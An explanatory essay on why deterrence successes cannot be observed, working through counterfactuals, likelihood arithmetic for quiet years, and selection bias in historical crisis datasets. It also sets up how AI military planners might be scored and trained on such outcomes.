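# Why deterrence success cannot be observed, and what that means for scoring AI planners

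## What counts as a deterrence success?

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to take an action by making it expect that the action will fail or do it more harm than good. The adversary is usually a state and the action usually an armed attack, though governments also speak of deterring blockades and cyberattacks. The idea dominated strategic thought during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each kept nuclear forces largely to deter the other from using its own. It has since returned to the centre of Western policy. *Dancing in the Dark* (Sweijs and Bertolini, 2023), a study of how analysts judge whether deterrence has worked, counts 33 uses of "deter" and "deterrence" in the eleven pages of NATO's 2022 strategic concept. Success is hard to judge because an adversary that was deterred and one that never planned to act both do nothing.

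*Deterrence theory* (Quackenbush, 2010), a review of the field, lists three things an adversary must believe for a threat to work: the defender has effective forces, those forces could inflict losses the adversary would not accept, and the defender would use them. The threat's credibility is the probability the adversary assigns to the last of these. "Threat" here includes a president's warning, but also a garrison, a naval patrol or a minefield, even if nobody mentions it.

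Threats deter by punishment or by denial. Under a threat of punishment, the adversary might get what it wants but would suffer retaliation afterwards; nuclear retaliation is the extreme case. A threat of denial aims to convince the adversary that its attack would fail, typically by putting enough troops, mines or air defences in its way. Most real postures mix the two. Denial also overlaps with defence, since a minefield that discourages an invasion will also hamper one. But an attack that the defenders repel still counts as a deterrence failure, even though the defence succeeded.

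In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence from compellence, the use of threats to make an adversary act or stop something it is already doing. A deterrent threat can stand for as long as the adversary doesn't take the forbidden action, but a compellent threat needs a deadline and usually requires the threatening side to move first.

### General, immediate and extended deterrence

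The political scientist Patrick Morgan distinguished general from immediate deterrence, and later researchers have kept his terms. General deterrence means keeping an adversary from making any challenge. Immediate deterrence means preventing an attack after a challenger has made a threat or demand. Morgan himself, as Quackenbush quotes him, distinguished the two by state of mind. In immediate deterrence at least one side is "seriously considering an attack", while in general deterrence the opponents keep armed forces to regulate their relationship although neither is close to using them. Outsiders cannot see what a government is seriously considering, so it is more practical to look for a visible challenge. *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon 2002) counts threats, demands, troop mobilisations and unilateral attempts to change the status quo as challenges.

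The ordinary years of the Cold War are the usual example of general deterrence. In most months neither superpower was about to attack, and both kept their missiles ready all the same. For immediate deterrence Quackenbush gives the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. The Soviet Union had already challenged the status quo by shipping missiles to Cuba, and Washington was trying to keep the confrontation from going any further. (Schelling files the same crisis under compellence, since the United States also wanted Moscow to remove what was already on the island. Both descriptions are fair, because one crisis can contain several threats aimed at several actions.)

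A crisis is therefore a sign that general deterrence has already failed. *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis* (Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues, 2024) starts from this point. Quackenbush models the order of events as a two-player game. The challenger first decides whether to make a challenge or leave things as they are. If it makes a challenge, the defender either gives way or stands firm. If the defender stands firm, the challenger either backs down or fights. General deterrence holds when the challenger makes no challenge, and immediate deterrence holds when it makes one and then backs down.

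Extended deterrence means protecting a third party, such as an ally, instead of oneself, and it can be general or immediate. The American force in South Korea is a long-running example. A Project Syndicate column put it at 28,500 troops and explained that North Korea cannot attack the South without killing Americans, which makes it much easier to believe that the United States would fight. In a quiet year, those troops serve general deterrence. If North Korea issued an ultimatum, they would be part of an attempt at immediate deterrence.

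### A claim about cause

Deterrence succeeds when no attack occurs and one would have occurred without the threat. For general deterrence, the same definition applies with "challenge" in place of "attack". Anyone can check whether an attack occurred, at least if it was an open one. Whether one would have occurred without the threat is a counterfactual, so calling the outcome a success means claiming that the threat prevented the attack. Sweijs and Bertolini trace this view of causation to David Hume, for whom one thing causes another when the second would not have existed without the first.

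Scholars who disagree sharply about how to code real crises accept a similar definition. In the dispute that Fearon reviews, both camps held that immediate deterrence succeeds when the challenger refrains from attacking because the defender has persuaded it that the consequences would be unacceptable. The word "because" makes success hard to check. This definition also differs slightly from the counterfactual one. Suppose a general staff calls off an invasion on Monday for fear of retaliation, but a coup on Tuesday would have ended the plan anyway. The threat persuaded the staff, but there would have been no attack without it either. The two-part definition doesn't count this as a success, which seems right if the question is whether the threat prevented an attack.

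Shorter definitions tend to omit the counterfactual. Quackenbush describes immediate deterrence as successful when the challenger backs down after the defender's threat, and in the game, general deterrence succeeds whenever no challenge comes. This is harmless in a game because the modeller specifies the challenger's preferences and so knows that it would like a change. Quackenbush also notes that a state content with the status quo needs no deterring. Outside a model, the analyst isn't given the challenger's preferences, and so can't safely infer from the absence of a challenge that deterrence worked.

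Applying the definition also requires specifying which attack, on whom, and over what period. Sweijs and Bertolini use Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine to show how much the judgment depends on these choices. The invasion looks like a failure of NATO's deterrence if the aim was to stop Russia from settling territorial disputes by force, but in 2023 deterrence looked like a success if the aim was to keep the war from spreading beyond Ukraine's borders. One can also object that Ukraine was never under NATO's protection, so the alliance had no deterrent there to fail.

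The period over which to judge a deterrent threat is hard to define because, as Schelling points out in comparing deterrence with compellence, such a threat has no timetable. The defender wants the adversary to hold off, preferably forever, so no date marks the threat's final success. An evaluator has to pick a cut-off date, and the choice will always be a bit arbitrary.

### Four kinds of adversary

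For a given action and period, an adversary either attacks or does not, and its choice might depend on whether the defender makes the threat. That gives four possibilities.

| Kind of adversary | What it does without the threat | What it does with the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Never attacks | No attack | No attack |
| Deterred | Attack | No attack |
| Attacks regardless | Attack | Attack |
| Provoked | No attack | Attack |

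Only the "deterred" row is a success. The "never attacks" row includes governments that have no wish to attack, those that would like to but lack the forces, and those too busy with trouble at home. Adversaries that attack regardless may value what they would gain so highly that no available threat outweighs it, or they may not believe the threat.

The "provoked" row covers threats that bring on the attack they were meant to prevent. Beardsley and colleagues, who analysed 300 international crises between 1963 and 2019, treat this as a constant risk in crisis bargaining. When a state escalates to show its strength, leaders on the other side may find it harder to back down, because their own public and allies worry that yielding would damage the country's reputation and invite further challenges. In Schelling's account, a threat can also provoke an attack if the other government believes it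 will be attacked whatever it does, since it then has a reason to strike first. A threat to shoot if the other side advances therefore works only together with an assurance not to shoot if it stops.

These labels describe an adversary facing a particular threat at a particular time. A government with no intention of attacking this year might need deterring next year, and it might ignore a diplomatic warning but be deterred by an armoured brigade.

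Now suppose that the defender makes the threat and no attack follows. The adversary belongs either to the "never attacks" row or to the "deterred" row, and nothing in the outcome tells them apart. The two rows differ only in the middle column, and once the defender has made its threat the right-hand column is the only one that anybody gets to see. As Sweijs and Bertolini put it, nobody can rerun history to see how things would have gone under other circumstances. An attack after a threat is ambiguous too, since the adversary may have been set on war all along or the threat may have provoked it. Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 can fit either description, depending on what one thinks American pressure did to the debate in Tokyo. Any single episode, with or without a threat, leaves two rows standing. (Whether a long run of quiet does better is a question of arithmetic.)

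Immediate deterrence, where the challenger has already made threats or moved troops, only partly avoids the problem, because leaders bluff and armies move troops for defensive reasons as well as offensive ones. Sweijs and Bertolini add that some leaders do not know what they intend until the last moment.

The 1961 Kuwait crisis illustrates how little even the participants may know. Britain had just agreed to give Kuwait military help if the ruling family asked, and Iraq, under Abdul Karim Qasim, claimed Kuwait as its own. Mobley, in *Gauging the Iraqi Threat to Kuwait in the 1960s*, uses declassified British files to reconstruct what followed. In late June the British ambassador in Baghdad and his military attaché sent reports suggesting that Iraq was preparing to move armour south. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which assessed such reports, convinced the British government that the risk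 of invasion was high, and Britain sent troops to Kuwait as an act of both extended and immediate deterrence.

Iraq did not invade. British reconnaissance aircraft searched for the tanks, often through severe haze, but did not find them. By mid-August the committee said only that it had no confirmation that the armoured regiment had moved. The ambassador believed the Iraqi force had turned back. If he was right and the British landing was the reason, Qasim belongs in the "deterred" row. But in March, before the quarrel over the defence agreement began, the committee had thought an invasion unlikely and had rated the Iraqi army as fit for little more than internal security. If there was never a serious plan, he belongs in the "never attacks" row, even though the observed outcome, a British landing and no invasion, is the same in both rows.

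Researchers can still narrow the possibilities. Sweijs and Bertolini advise analysts to establish first that the adversary had a plausible motive, the means and an opportunity to act, and that it held back after the deterrent effort. The analyst then argues separately for what the adversary would have done without that effort, using records of its decisions and comparisons with similar cases. They accept that the result is usually a plausible explanation, not a proof.

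Their example is Taiwan. The United States had grown more explicit about defending the island, and China had not invaded it. But observers disagreed about whether Beijing wanted to invade, some thought it could not yet mount such a complex operation, and its leaders may have had more pressing problems at home. If an invasion is too hard because of the forces defending Taiwan, that is deterrence by denial, but a shortage of Chinese landing ships is not, and the two can be difficult to tell apart from a distance.

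### AI planners, scores and rewards

An AI planner is an AI system that proposes or chooses military deployments, signals or threats to serve a stated objective, such as keeping a stretch of border free from attack. It might schedule naval patrols, or recommend moving a squadron to an ally's airfield during a crisis and let an officer decide.

Scoring a planner means applying a fixed rule that turns a record of what happened into a number. The rule is simple for a chess program, which gets one point for a win, half a point for a draw, and nothing for a loss. The game itself determines the result. People can use such scores to compare two planners or to decide whether to keep using one.

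A reward is a score used to train a system. The system makes choices, a rule assigns a number to the outcome, and a training procedure makes choices followed by high numbers more likely. Over many rounds, the system's behaviour shifts towards whatever raised the number. The system doesn't need to want points or understand what the rule's designers intended.

The rule can use only what someone has recorded or estimated. The record of a deterrent deployment would show what the planner proposed, which forces moved and when, and whether an attack followed, but not which row of the table described the adversary.

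## Why does a quiet period say so little about whether a threat worked?

Suppose a defender keeps a garrison on a border and a year passes without an attack. How much anyone can learn from that year depends on two quantities. The baseline risk, p, is the probability that the adversary would attack during the year if the defender made no threat. The deterrent effect, d, is the share of would-be attacks that the threat prevents. With p at 5% and d at 90%, 1,000 such years would bring about 50 attacks without the garrison. The garrison prevents 45 of them, and five happen anyway. In general, an attack occurs despite the threat with probability p(1 − d), so

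chance of a quiet year = 1 − p(1 − d).

This assumes for the moment that the threat provokes nobody. If the garrison is useless, d is 0 and 95% of years are quiet. If d is 90%, 99.5% of years are quiet. The second garrison cuts attacks by 90%, but nearly every year is quiet with either one.

### One quiet year, and sixty-five

The usual way to weigh such evidence is a likelihood ratio, the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. The probability of a quiet year is 0.995 if the garrison is effective and 0.95 if it is useless, so the ratio is 1.047. An analyst who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now put the probability that the garrison is effective at 51%.

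If the years are independent, their ratios multiply. A quiet decade raises the ratio to only 1.6 and the analyst's confidence that the garrison works to 61%. A useless garrison would also get through a decade without an attack about 60% of the time. Reaching 20 to 1 takes 65 quiet years in a row. The Cold War, counted from 1947 to 1991, lasted 44 years without open war between the superpowers, which gives a ratio of a little under 8 to 1 with the same p and d.

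A better deterrent would hardly shorten the wait. Even with a perfect one, it takes 59 years to reach 20 to 1, because the useless garrison also has so many quiet years. The wait is much longer if attacks are rarer. At p = 1%, telling d = 90% from d = 0 takes about 330 years. Two threats that both work are even harder to tell apart, which matters when comparing two planners.

Counting months instead of years doesn't help, because it gives twelve times as many observations but each provides about a twelfth as much evidence. A higher risk does help. If the 5% applied to each day, 65 days would be enough, which is why deterrence is easier to measure for frequent offences.

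The 65-year figure also depends on p and d remaining constant. Over 65 years, governments fall, armies re-equip and territorial disputes lapse, so the early years may have little to do with the adversary the defender faces at the end.

### When nobody knows the baseline risk

So far the analyst has known that p is 5%. In practice p is usually what the analysts are arguing about, and without it waiting longer no longer helps. Compare an adversary that would attack in 5% of years, facing a threat that prevents 90% of attacks, with an adversary that would attack in only 0.5% of years, facing a threat that does nothing. Both end up attacking in 0.5% of years. Many other combinations give the same result:

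| Baseline risk (p) | Deterrent effect (d) | Attacks per 1,000 years | Attacks prevented per 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0% | 5 | 0 |
| 1% | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| 5% | 90% | 5 | 45 |
| 50% | 99% | 5 | 495 |

The probability of any attack record depends on p and d only through the product p(1 − d), so pairs of values with the same product give every record the same probability, however long it is. Statisticians say that such data do not identify p and d, and collecting more data does not help. After ten thousand years, an evaluator could be confident that the attack rate was near 0.5%, but d could still be anything from 0 to 99.5%.

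Two analysts can therefore agree on every fact in the record and still disagree about whether the threat worked. Suppose one thinks that p, the chance of an attack in a given year without the threat, is 50%. That analyst will credit the threat with preventing an attack roughly every other year, while one who puts p at 0.5% will credit it with almost nothing. They could resolve the disagreement only with other evidence about p, such as captured war plans or a stretch of years without the threat.

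A quiet record also does not show that the threat was useless. Similarly, the National Research Council's *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012) notes that when a study of capital punishment fails to reject the hypothesis of no effect, it has not shown that the hypothesis is correct.

### How many quiet years are successes?

Suppose the analyst knows for certain that p = 5% and d = 90%. Few quiet years are still deterrence successes, even though the garrison works so well. Of 1,000 years, 995 are quiet. In 950 of those the adversary would not have attacked anyway, and in the other 45 the garrison prevented an attack. A defence minister who claimed credit for every quiet year would therefore be right about 4.5% of the time.

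The 90% is a share of would-be attacks and the 4.5% is a share of quiet years, so both are correct. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines the two quantities for causes in general. The probability of necessity is the chance that an outcome would not have happened without the cause, given that both happened. With the threat as the cause and quiet as the outcome, it is (0.995 − 0.95)/0.995, or 4.5%. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that the cause would have produced the outcome in a case where neither was present. Here, that is the chance that a threat would have prevented the attack in a year that had an attack and no threat, which is (0.995 − 0.95)/(1 − 0.95), or 90%.

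Courts face a similar question when someone falls ill after an exposure. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often assigned responsibility when the exposure more than doubles the rate of the illness, because it then more likely than not caused a given case. The garrison multiplies the rate of quiet years by only 1.047. For a quiet year to be more likely than not a success, p has to exceed 1/(1 + d), which is about 53% when d is 90%. An ordinary year between rivals will rarely meet that condition, but a crisis with troops already massed on the border might. Crises are therefore a better place to look for successes, provided the adversary was likely to attack.

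### Threats that provoke

The 4.5% also depends on the threat never provoking an attack, an assumption that Tian and Pearl call monotonicity. Without it, the figure becomes a range from 4.5% to 5.03%. At the low end, all five attacks in 1,000 years would have happened without the garrison, so it prevented 45 of the original 50. At the high end, the garrison provoked all five, so it must have prevented all 50. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) treats causes and outcomes with more than two possible values, which would suit a threat that can be a warning, a patrol or a brigade, and it also gives upper and lower bounds instead of a single number.

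The range is this narrow only because the attack rates with and without the garrison are both known. When the rate without it is unknown, a record can be mostly quiet even though the threat provokes more attacks than it prevents. If q is the probability that the threat provokes an attack in a year that would otherwise have been quiet, the chance of an attack in a given year is p(1 − d) + (1 − p)q. If p stays at 5%, d stays at 90% and q is 10%, then over 1,000 years the threat prevents 45 attacks and provokes 95, doubling the attack rate from 5% to 10%. Yet nine years in ten are still quiet, and about a third of decades pass without any attack. A diligent historian could even document real successes, because the threat did prevent an attack in 45 of the 900 quiet years.

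The threat does net harm whenever q exceeds pd/(1 − p), which is 4.7% in this example. If p were 0.5%, that threshold would fall to just under 0.5%. When attacks are rare, there are few to prevent and many quiet years in which the threat could provoke one, so a slight tendency to provoke can outweigh a strong deterrent effect. That tendency deserves attention because, according to Sweijs and Bertolini, rivals often regard each other as the challenger, so a deployment meant as protection can look like preparation for an attack.

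### The missing outcome

Statisticians meet the same difficulty in medicine and education. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, describes it using a framework he credits to Donald Rubin. A cause acts on a unit, which here would be one adversary in one year. Each unit has two potential outcomes, one with the threat and one without, and the causal effect is the difference between them. The four kinds of adversary described earlier are the four possible pairs of outcomes. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same unit, and Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. *Problem of causal inference* describes it as a missing-data problem, in which at least half the data needed to calculate an individual effect can never be observed.

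*A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) describes this problem for ARMOR, a program that schedules police checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport. Measuring deterrence would require knowing the number of attacks that did not occur because of the security, which the paper calls "a generally unmeasurable counterfactual".

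Holland describes two ways around the problem. One is to assume that the missing outcome equals something observed at another time or on a similar unit. Someone who flicks a light switch is sure that it lit the room, because the room was dark a moment ago and would presumably have stayed dark. The military equivalent would be to withdraw the garrison for a year, see what happens and then send it back. This works only if the adversary would respond the same way in both years, although it may have a new government by the second. The first trial must also not affect the second, but a withdrawal will probably have taught the adversary something about the defender's resolve.

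The other way is to estimate an average over many cases rather than judge a single one. If units receive the threat at random, we can estimate p from the years without it, and d by comparing those years with the years that have it. A proper experiment would therefore solve the identification problem, but governments don't choose at random which allies to protect. Taylor and colleagues consider even switching an airport system on and off on different days "at best impractical and at worst unethical".

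Without the lottery, the comparison can mislead badly. Suppose a government sends troops only in tense years, when p is 5%, and keeps them at home in calm years, when p is 0.5%. If the troops prevent 90% of attacks, tense and calm years have the same attack rate, 0.5%, and a simple comparison would find that the troops had no effect.

Even a perfect experiment would yield only the average effect. If an attack counts as 1 and quiet as 0, the original garrison, which provokes nobody, changes the outcome by −0.045 on average, but its effect in any particular year is either −1 or 0. A government that wants to know whether its troops prevented a war last year is asking about that one year. Holland warns that when effects vary a lot between units (here, years), the average may be irrelevant to the one unit somebody cares about, however carefully researchers estimate it.

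### What an attack reveals

Attacks are visible, so perhaps one could judge threats by their failures instead. Project Syndicate's *Dilemmas of Deterrence* recounts that, starting in December 2021, President Joe Biden warned Vladimir Putin that Russia would face severe new sanctions if it invaded Ukraine. Russia invaded anyway, which shows without any counterfactual that the warning did not prevent the invasion.

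This objection is strong when p is known. At p = 5%, an attack is ten times as likely under a useless threat as under one with d = 90%, so one attack is about as much evidence against the threat as 50 quiet years are for it. The attack also proves that the threat is not perfect.

But an attack doesn't show that the threat is worthless in general. With p at 5%, a garrison that prevents 90% of attacks will still suffer at least one in about 22% of fifty-year periods. An attack such as Japan's in 1941 also doesn't show whether the threat provoked it. That matters for what to do next, since a stronger threat may be needed if the adversary was bent on war, and a milder one if the adversary was provoked.

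When p is unknown, a failure can even be evidence that the threat works. Suppose the analyst is unsure whether the adversary is dangerous but mostly restrained by the threat (p = 50%, d = 90%) or mild and unaffected by it (p = 1%, d = 0). The first adversary attacks in 5% of years and the second in 1%. An attack is then five times as likely if the threat works, so it should make the analyst more confident that the threat works. This happens because an attack is evidence about the adversary as well as about the threat. For the two adversaries that both attack in 0.5% of years, an attack does not change the odds.

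Attacks in years without a threat would be more useful, because they provide evidence about p alone, but a defender that always keeps its threat in place never observes any. Another problem, which Sweijs and Bertolini point out, is that researchers who collect cases of deterrence will tend to find too many failures and too few successes, because restraint often doesn't leave traces as violence does.

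## What did studies of past crises show about how often deterrence works?

The best-known early case studies covered almost only failures. In *Deterrence in American Foreign Policy* (1974), the political scientists Alexander George and Richard Smoke compared eleven episodes, from the Berlin blockade of 1948 to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, by asking the same questions of each. None of the eleven was an unambiguous success for the United States, as Levy (2008) notes in *Deterrence and Coercive Diplomacy*, a review of George's work.

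George and Smoke sorted the failures by what the challenger did. Some challengers thought the American commitment was weak and presented Washington with a fait accompli. Others, like China in the Taiwan Strait in 1954–55, tried a limited, reversible probe to find out how far the commitment went. A challenger that believed the commitment was firm might still try to wear it down with controlled pressure, which is how George and Smoke interpreted the Berlin blockade. Deterrence nearly always failed gradually, which gave the defender some warning but also let the challenger adjust its tactics. The challenger had usually decided beforehand that it could calculate and control the risks.

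The outbreak of the Korean War in 1950 is an odd entry on this list. George and Smoke called it "less a failure of attempted deterrence" than a failure to use deterrence properly. Schaub (2009), in *When Is Deterrence Necessary?*, gives it as an example of a defender wrongly concluding that an adversary doesn't need deterring, because Secretary of State Dean Acheson had publicly left South Korea outside the American defensive perimeter a few months before the invasion. If there was no threat, the attack is evidence about the baseline risk of attack but provides little evidence about whether threats work.

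Richard Ned Lebow's *Between Peace and War* (1981) and Janice Gross Stein's studies of the Middle East were more pessimistic. According to Fearon, Lebow and Stein found that threats made during a crisis very rarely succeeded, and their explanation was psychological: leaders with strong reasons to challenge tend to ignore a counterthreat or react violently to it. Lebow went further than critics who thought governments used deterrence clumsily or in the wrong places. He considered deterrence inherently flawed, both as a strategy and as a theory, and didn't expect reformulating the theory to help.

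Anyone who read these books in the 1980s could easily have concluded that deterrence usually fails.

### What a sample of crises leaves out

Achen and Snidal (1989), in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*, replied that the books could not support that conclusion. They defended rational deterrence theory, in which a challenger compares the results it expects from attacking and from not attacking, so a more believable threat should deter more often. They judged the case studies' tests of this theory "so biased as to be useless".

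The failure rate in a collection of past crises can't be used as the failure rate of deterrence, because the collection leaves out the episodes where most of the successes would be. Suppose a government is tempted to challenge a rival. If it finds the rival's threat convincing, it will probably do nothing, and historians will have no crisis to write about. A crisis begins only if general deterrence fails, because the government doubts the threat or wants the prize badly enough to go ahead anyway.

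An invented example shows how much the rate of attack in crises can differ from the rate among all governments tempted to make a challenge. Of 1,000 such governments, 100 make a challenge, and 60 of those go on to attack. A historian who studies all 100 crises finds that deterrence failed in 60% of them, but only 6% of the 1,000 governments attacked. Even perfect files on every crisis would not let the historian calculate the 6%, because they contain nothing about the 900 governments that never made a challenge.

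The historian's 60% is still correct as the rate at which governments that have already made a challenge go on to attack. It is wrong only if someone quotes it as the rate for deterrence in general.

Studying only failures also makes it hard to identify their causes. Suppose the historian finds that leaders misjudged the risks in 50 of the 60 attacks. If leaders misjudged the risks at the same rate in the 940 cases without an attack, misjudgement doesn't explain why those 60 governments attacked and the others did not. The historian has to examine both groups to tell whether it does.

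Achen and Snidal called case studies essential for building theories, because close study of a few episodes turns up variables and patterns that nobody would have thought to look for. But they objected to using the same episodes to test a theory.

The journal *World Politics* printed several responses in the same issue. George and Smoke (1989), in *Deterrence and Foreign Policy*, replied that the same outcome can come about through different causal processes, which they called equifinality. Deterrence may fail because the challenger doubts the defender's commitment, or because the challenger accepts the commitment but sees a way around it. They thought a universal law could not capture such differences, so they preferred "contingent generalizations", which hold only under stated conditions. They also pointed to a footnote in which Achen and Snidal admitted that game theorists were still struggling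 to produce a satisfactory version of the theory, while remaining confident that its main conclusions were foreseeable.

This reply does not change the arithmetic, but for George and Smoke's own purposes it doesn't need to. Levy points out that a lack of clear successes does little harm to a study that aims to list the ways deterrence fails, although it would be a serious problem for one that aimed to test hypotheses. Similarly, a doctor who examines only fatal heart attacks can learn a lot about how hearts fail, but not what share of patients survive.

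Lebow and Stein attacked the theory itself, arguing, in Fearon's summary, that it lacked any empirical foundation. Showing that crises give the wrong rate does not show that the right rate is low. But to believe that the threat held back many of the 900 governments that stayed quiet, one needs some reason to think that governments respond to threats roughly as the theory predicts, which was the point in dispute.

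Robert Jervis also took part. Ten years earlier, his *Deterrence Theory Revisited* (1979), a review of George and Smoke's book, had called deterrence theory the most important American theory of international relations and listed its gaps. It was unclear where the theory stopped applying, and it did not deal with rewards or explain how a state could change an adversary's motives. A government that stays quiet because its rival has offered it a trade agreement also counts among the 900.

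### Counting every quiet case as a success

According to the selection argument, studying only crises leaves out deterrence successes, but the cases left out aren't necessarily all successes. Some of the 900 tempted governments may have dropped the idea for reasons other than deterrence, such as an unready army or a new minister with other plans. The 40 that made a challenge and then backed down may have been bluffing.

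As with the garrison, the deterrent effect depends on the unknown baseline risk. Suppose the threat provoked no government into attacking. Then d is 94% if all 1,000 would have attacked without the threat, and zero if only 60 would have. So 6% is a better estimate than 60% of how often tempted governments attack, but it doesn't measure deterrence.

The count is more misleading if it isn't limited to governments that were tempted to attack. If it also includes 9,000 governments that have no quarrel with anybody, there are still only 60 attacks, so a defender that takes credit for every case without an attack can report a success rate of 99.4%. It can bring that rate as close to 100% as it likes by adding more pairs of friendly countries.

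*Rational Deterrence Theory Revisited* (1995), a review of this debate, describes both errors. If a government decides not to make a threat because it foresees the defender's reaction, deterrence has worked, but the usual ways of collecting data will miss it. If a government makes a threat and fails to get what it wants for some unrelated reason, researchers may wrongly credit the defender's warning. Sweijs and Bertolini call the second error the problem of the dog that didn't bark, after the Sherlock Holmes story.

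Pairs of countries with no quarrel make deterrence look stronger in a simple count of quiet cases, but weaker in a study that compares two groups. Achen and Snidal discuss research by Erich Weede, who asked whether an alliance with the same superpower made war between two countries less likely. Suppose the probability of war is ten percentage points lower for the allied pairs, but half of all the pairs in the sample never had hostile intentions. The whole difference must then come from the other half, where it is 20 points. Achen and Snidal regarded studies like Weede's as impure but useful, because the direction of this bias is at least known. That holds only if the two groups are otherwise alike, and alliances are not assigned at random.

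### Thirty-four successes or two

Paul Huth and Bruce Russett tried to avoid studying only failures by collecting crises in which extended immediate deterrence had either succeeded or failed. They included a case only if a challenger had threatened a smaller state (the protégé) and a defender had responded with its own threat. According to Fearon's article *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (1994), they then asked whether the challenger acted on its threat and, if so, whether the defender fought.

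A case counted as a failure if the challenger used force on more than a small scale, with a threshold of about 200 deaths, or if the defender made substantial concessions under the threat of force. All other cases counted as successes. In the final version of the data, 34 of 58 crises (59%) were successes.

The entry rule also leaves out crises in which no defender made a counterthreat. If a challenger threatens a small country and no other country threatens to respond, the case is left out of the data, whatever the outcome. The 59% therefore covers only crises with both a challenge and a counterthreat. It is comparable to the 40 out of 100 in the invented example, and neither figure estimates how often general deterrence works.

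Lebow and Stein went through the same history, coding every case themselves and having students code it independently. They accepted only ten of the 58 cases as deterrence encounters, and at most two of those as successes. They did not count the rest as failures, because in their view most involved no real attempt at deterrence or no real intention to attack. Their success rate is therefore at most two out of ten, rather than two out of 58.

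The number of discarded cases is less clear, because Fearon gives it as 53, 41 and 43 in different places, and the figures seem to refer to different lists. Lebow and Stein started from an earlier version of the data and assessed only 51 of the final 58 crises, and taking ten from 51 leaves 41. The 53 is out of 67 cases drawn from both the 1984 and the 1988 collections. The 43 also refers to both collections but seems to cover only cases dropped because the challenger's intention or the defender's effort was in doubt. Lebow and Stein (1990) also explain in *Deterrence* that they coded three compound cases twice, which brought one of the collections to 57.

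In one of the two successes, the United States dissuaded Turkey from invading Cyprus in 1964. In the other, Egypt kept Israel from attacking Syria in May 1967. Huth and Russett (1990), in *Testing Deterrence Theory*, rejected both. They excluded the first because the United States had threatened to suspend economic aid, and their data covered only military threats. They coded the second as a failure because Israel attacked Syria about a week later, in the Six-Day War. The two teams' final codings therefore have no successes in common.

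Other researchers had disagreed in the same way. Achen and Snidal mention the 1958 crisis over Quemoy, an island held by Taiwan just off the Chinese coast. Russett had coded it as a success in earlier work, George and Smoke had coded it as a failure, and Lebow left it out because he did not think it acute enough. The Berlin blockade is a failure for George and Smoke and a success for Huth and Russett. They differ mainly over which action the United States was supposed to be deterring, rather than over what happened. The Soviet Union cut the land routes to West Berlin but did not attack the city. Huth and Russett considered only the use of military force, while George and Smoke also counted lesser encroachments. Levy treats the Berlin crises as failures at one level and successes at another, which seems sensible but cannot be recorded as a single entry in a table.

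### Troop movements or documents

Both teams defined success the same way but disagreed about how to tell whether a challenger had meant to attack.

Huth and Russett counted a crisis as a case of deterrence only if someone in the challenger's political or military leadership was recommending or considering force, and visible behaviour, such as official statements or troop movements, showed it. Lebow and Stein objected that governments move troops for many purposes. They wanted several kinds of historical evidence, read in context, and in practice gave most weight to documents. By that standard, Germany had never seriously considered attacking France over Morocco in 1911, and Japan had no immediate plans to invade Mongolia in 1936. They also excluded the 1961 Kuwait crisis because they thought Qasim was probably bluffing.

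If some challengers were bluffing, counting them inflates the success rate, because a bluffer who meets resistance backs down and looks deterred. If 10 of Huth and Russett's 34 successes involved challengers who never meant to attack, removing them leaves 24 successes in 48 crises, or 50%. Removing 20 leaves 14 in 38, or 37%, and removing 30 leaves 4 in 28, or 14%. The actual correction would be less simple, because in some of the failures the defender made concessions, and a bluffer can win concessions too. But the example shows how much of the gap between the two teams' success rates could come solely from how they judged challengers' intentions.

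A strict requirement for documentary evidence creates a different risk, because it will tend to exclude real successes. A leader who considers an invasion on Tuesday and drops the idea on Wednesday because of the defender's fleet may leave no written record. The faster a threat works, the less evidence there will be of a serious plan.

A historian who knows that no attack came may also find it easier to believe that nobody intended one. For this reason, Huth and Russett argued that researchers should judge how serious a challenger was by rules written without regard to the outcome and applied consistently to every case. They accepted that intent was an important problem, but said that Lebow and Stein had no such rules.

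Huth and Russett also questioned how Lebow and Stein could be so sure of the potential attackers' intentions. No documents existed for a number of the cases, yet Lebow and Stein claimed that intentions were uncertain in only one, Indonesia's dispute with the Netherlands over western New Guinea. Huth and Russett thought that choosing only serious challengers made sense for Lebow and Stein's own research, which asked whether strongly motivated leaders misjudge risks, but was the wrong way to find out when deterrence succeeds.

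A similar objection applied to defenders. Lebow and Stein counted a case as deterrence only if the defender had demonstrated its resolve. But researchers suspect that resolve helps make deterrence work, and if they discard weak and hesitant threats before the analysis, they can't find out whether those threats fail more often.

Huth and Russett also pointed to their statistical model, which predicted the outcome correctly in 78% of cases in 1984 and 84% in the later version. The model clearly does better than predicting "success" every time, which would have been right in 59% of the 58 crises. But it predicts the outcome coded in the data, where a bluffer who backed down counts as a success. A model could be very good at predicting which challengers back down without measuring how many the threat had stopped.

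They were not entirely consistent about bluffing. Fearon notes that in one place they defended keeping bluffs and probes in the sample, while in another they described efforts to tell bluffs from true intentions. They had also deleted some early cases when new evidence indicated that the supposed attacker never intended to attack. Lebow and Stein wanted them to delete many more cases for roughly the same reason.

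Neither team established what would have happened without the threat. Lebow and Stein say that this question is beyond the scope of their article. Fearon finds that strange, because they discarded so many cases on the grounds that the challenger would not have attacked anyway. So neither 34 nor two is a strict count of deterrence successes. The 34 are crises that ended without serious fighting or large concessions after a threat, and the two are crises in which Lebow and Stein were also satisfied that both sides were serious. Fearon attributes the low second figure to a selection effect among challengers.

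### When the defender also makes concessions

A challenger may stop because it was threatened, because it was offered something, or both. Munich in 1938 is the standard example. Hitler wanted to attack Czechoslovakia, and the prospect of war with Britain and France seems to have helped dissuade him. But Britain and France also gave in to his threats and let Germany take the Sudetenland, the Czech border region with a large German population. Deterrence succeeded if the aim was to prevent an attack in the autumn of 1938, but failed if the aim was to keep Germany from taking Czech territory by threats.

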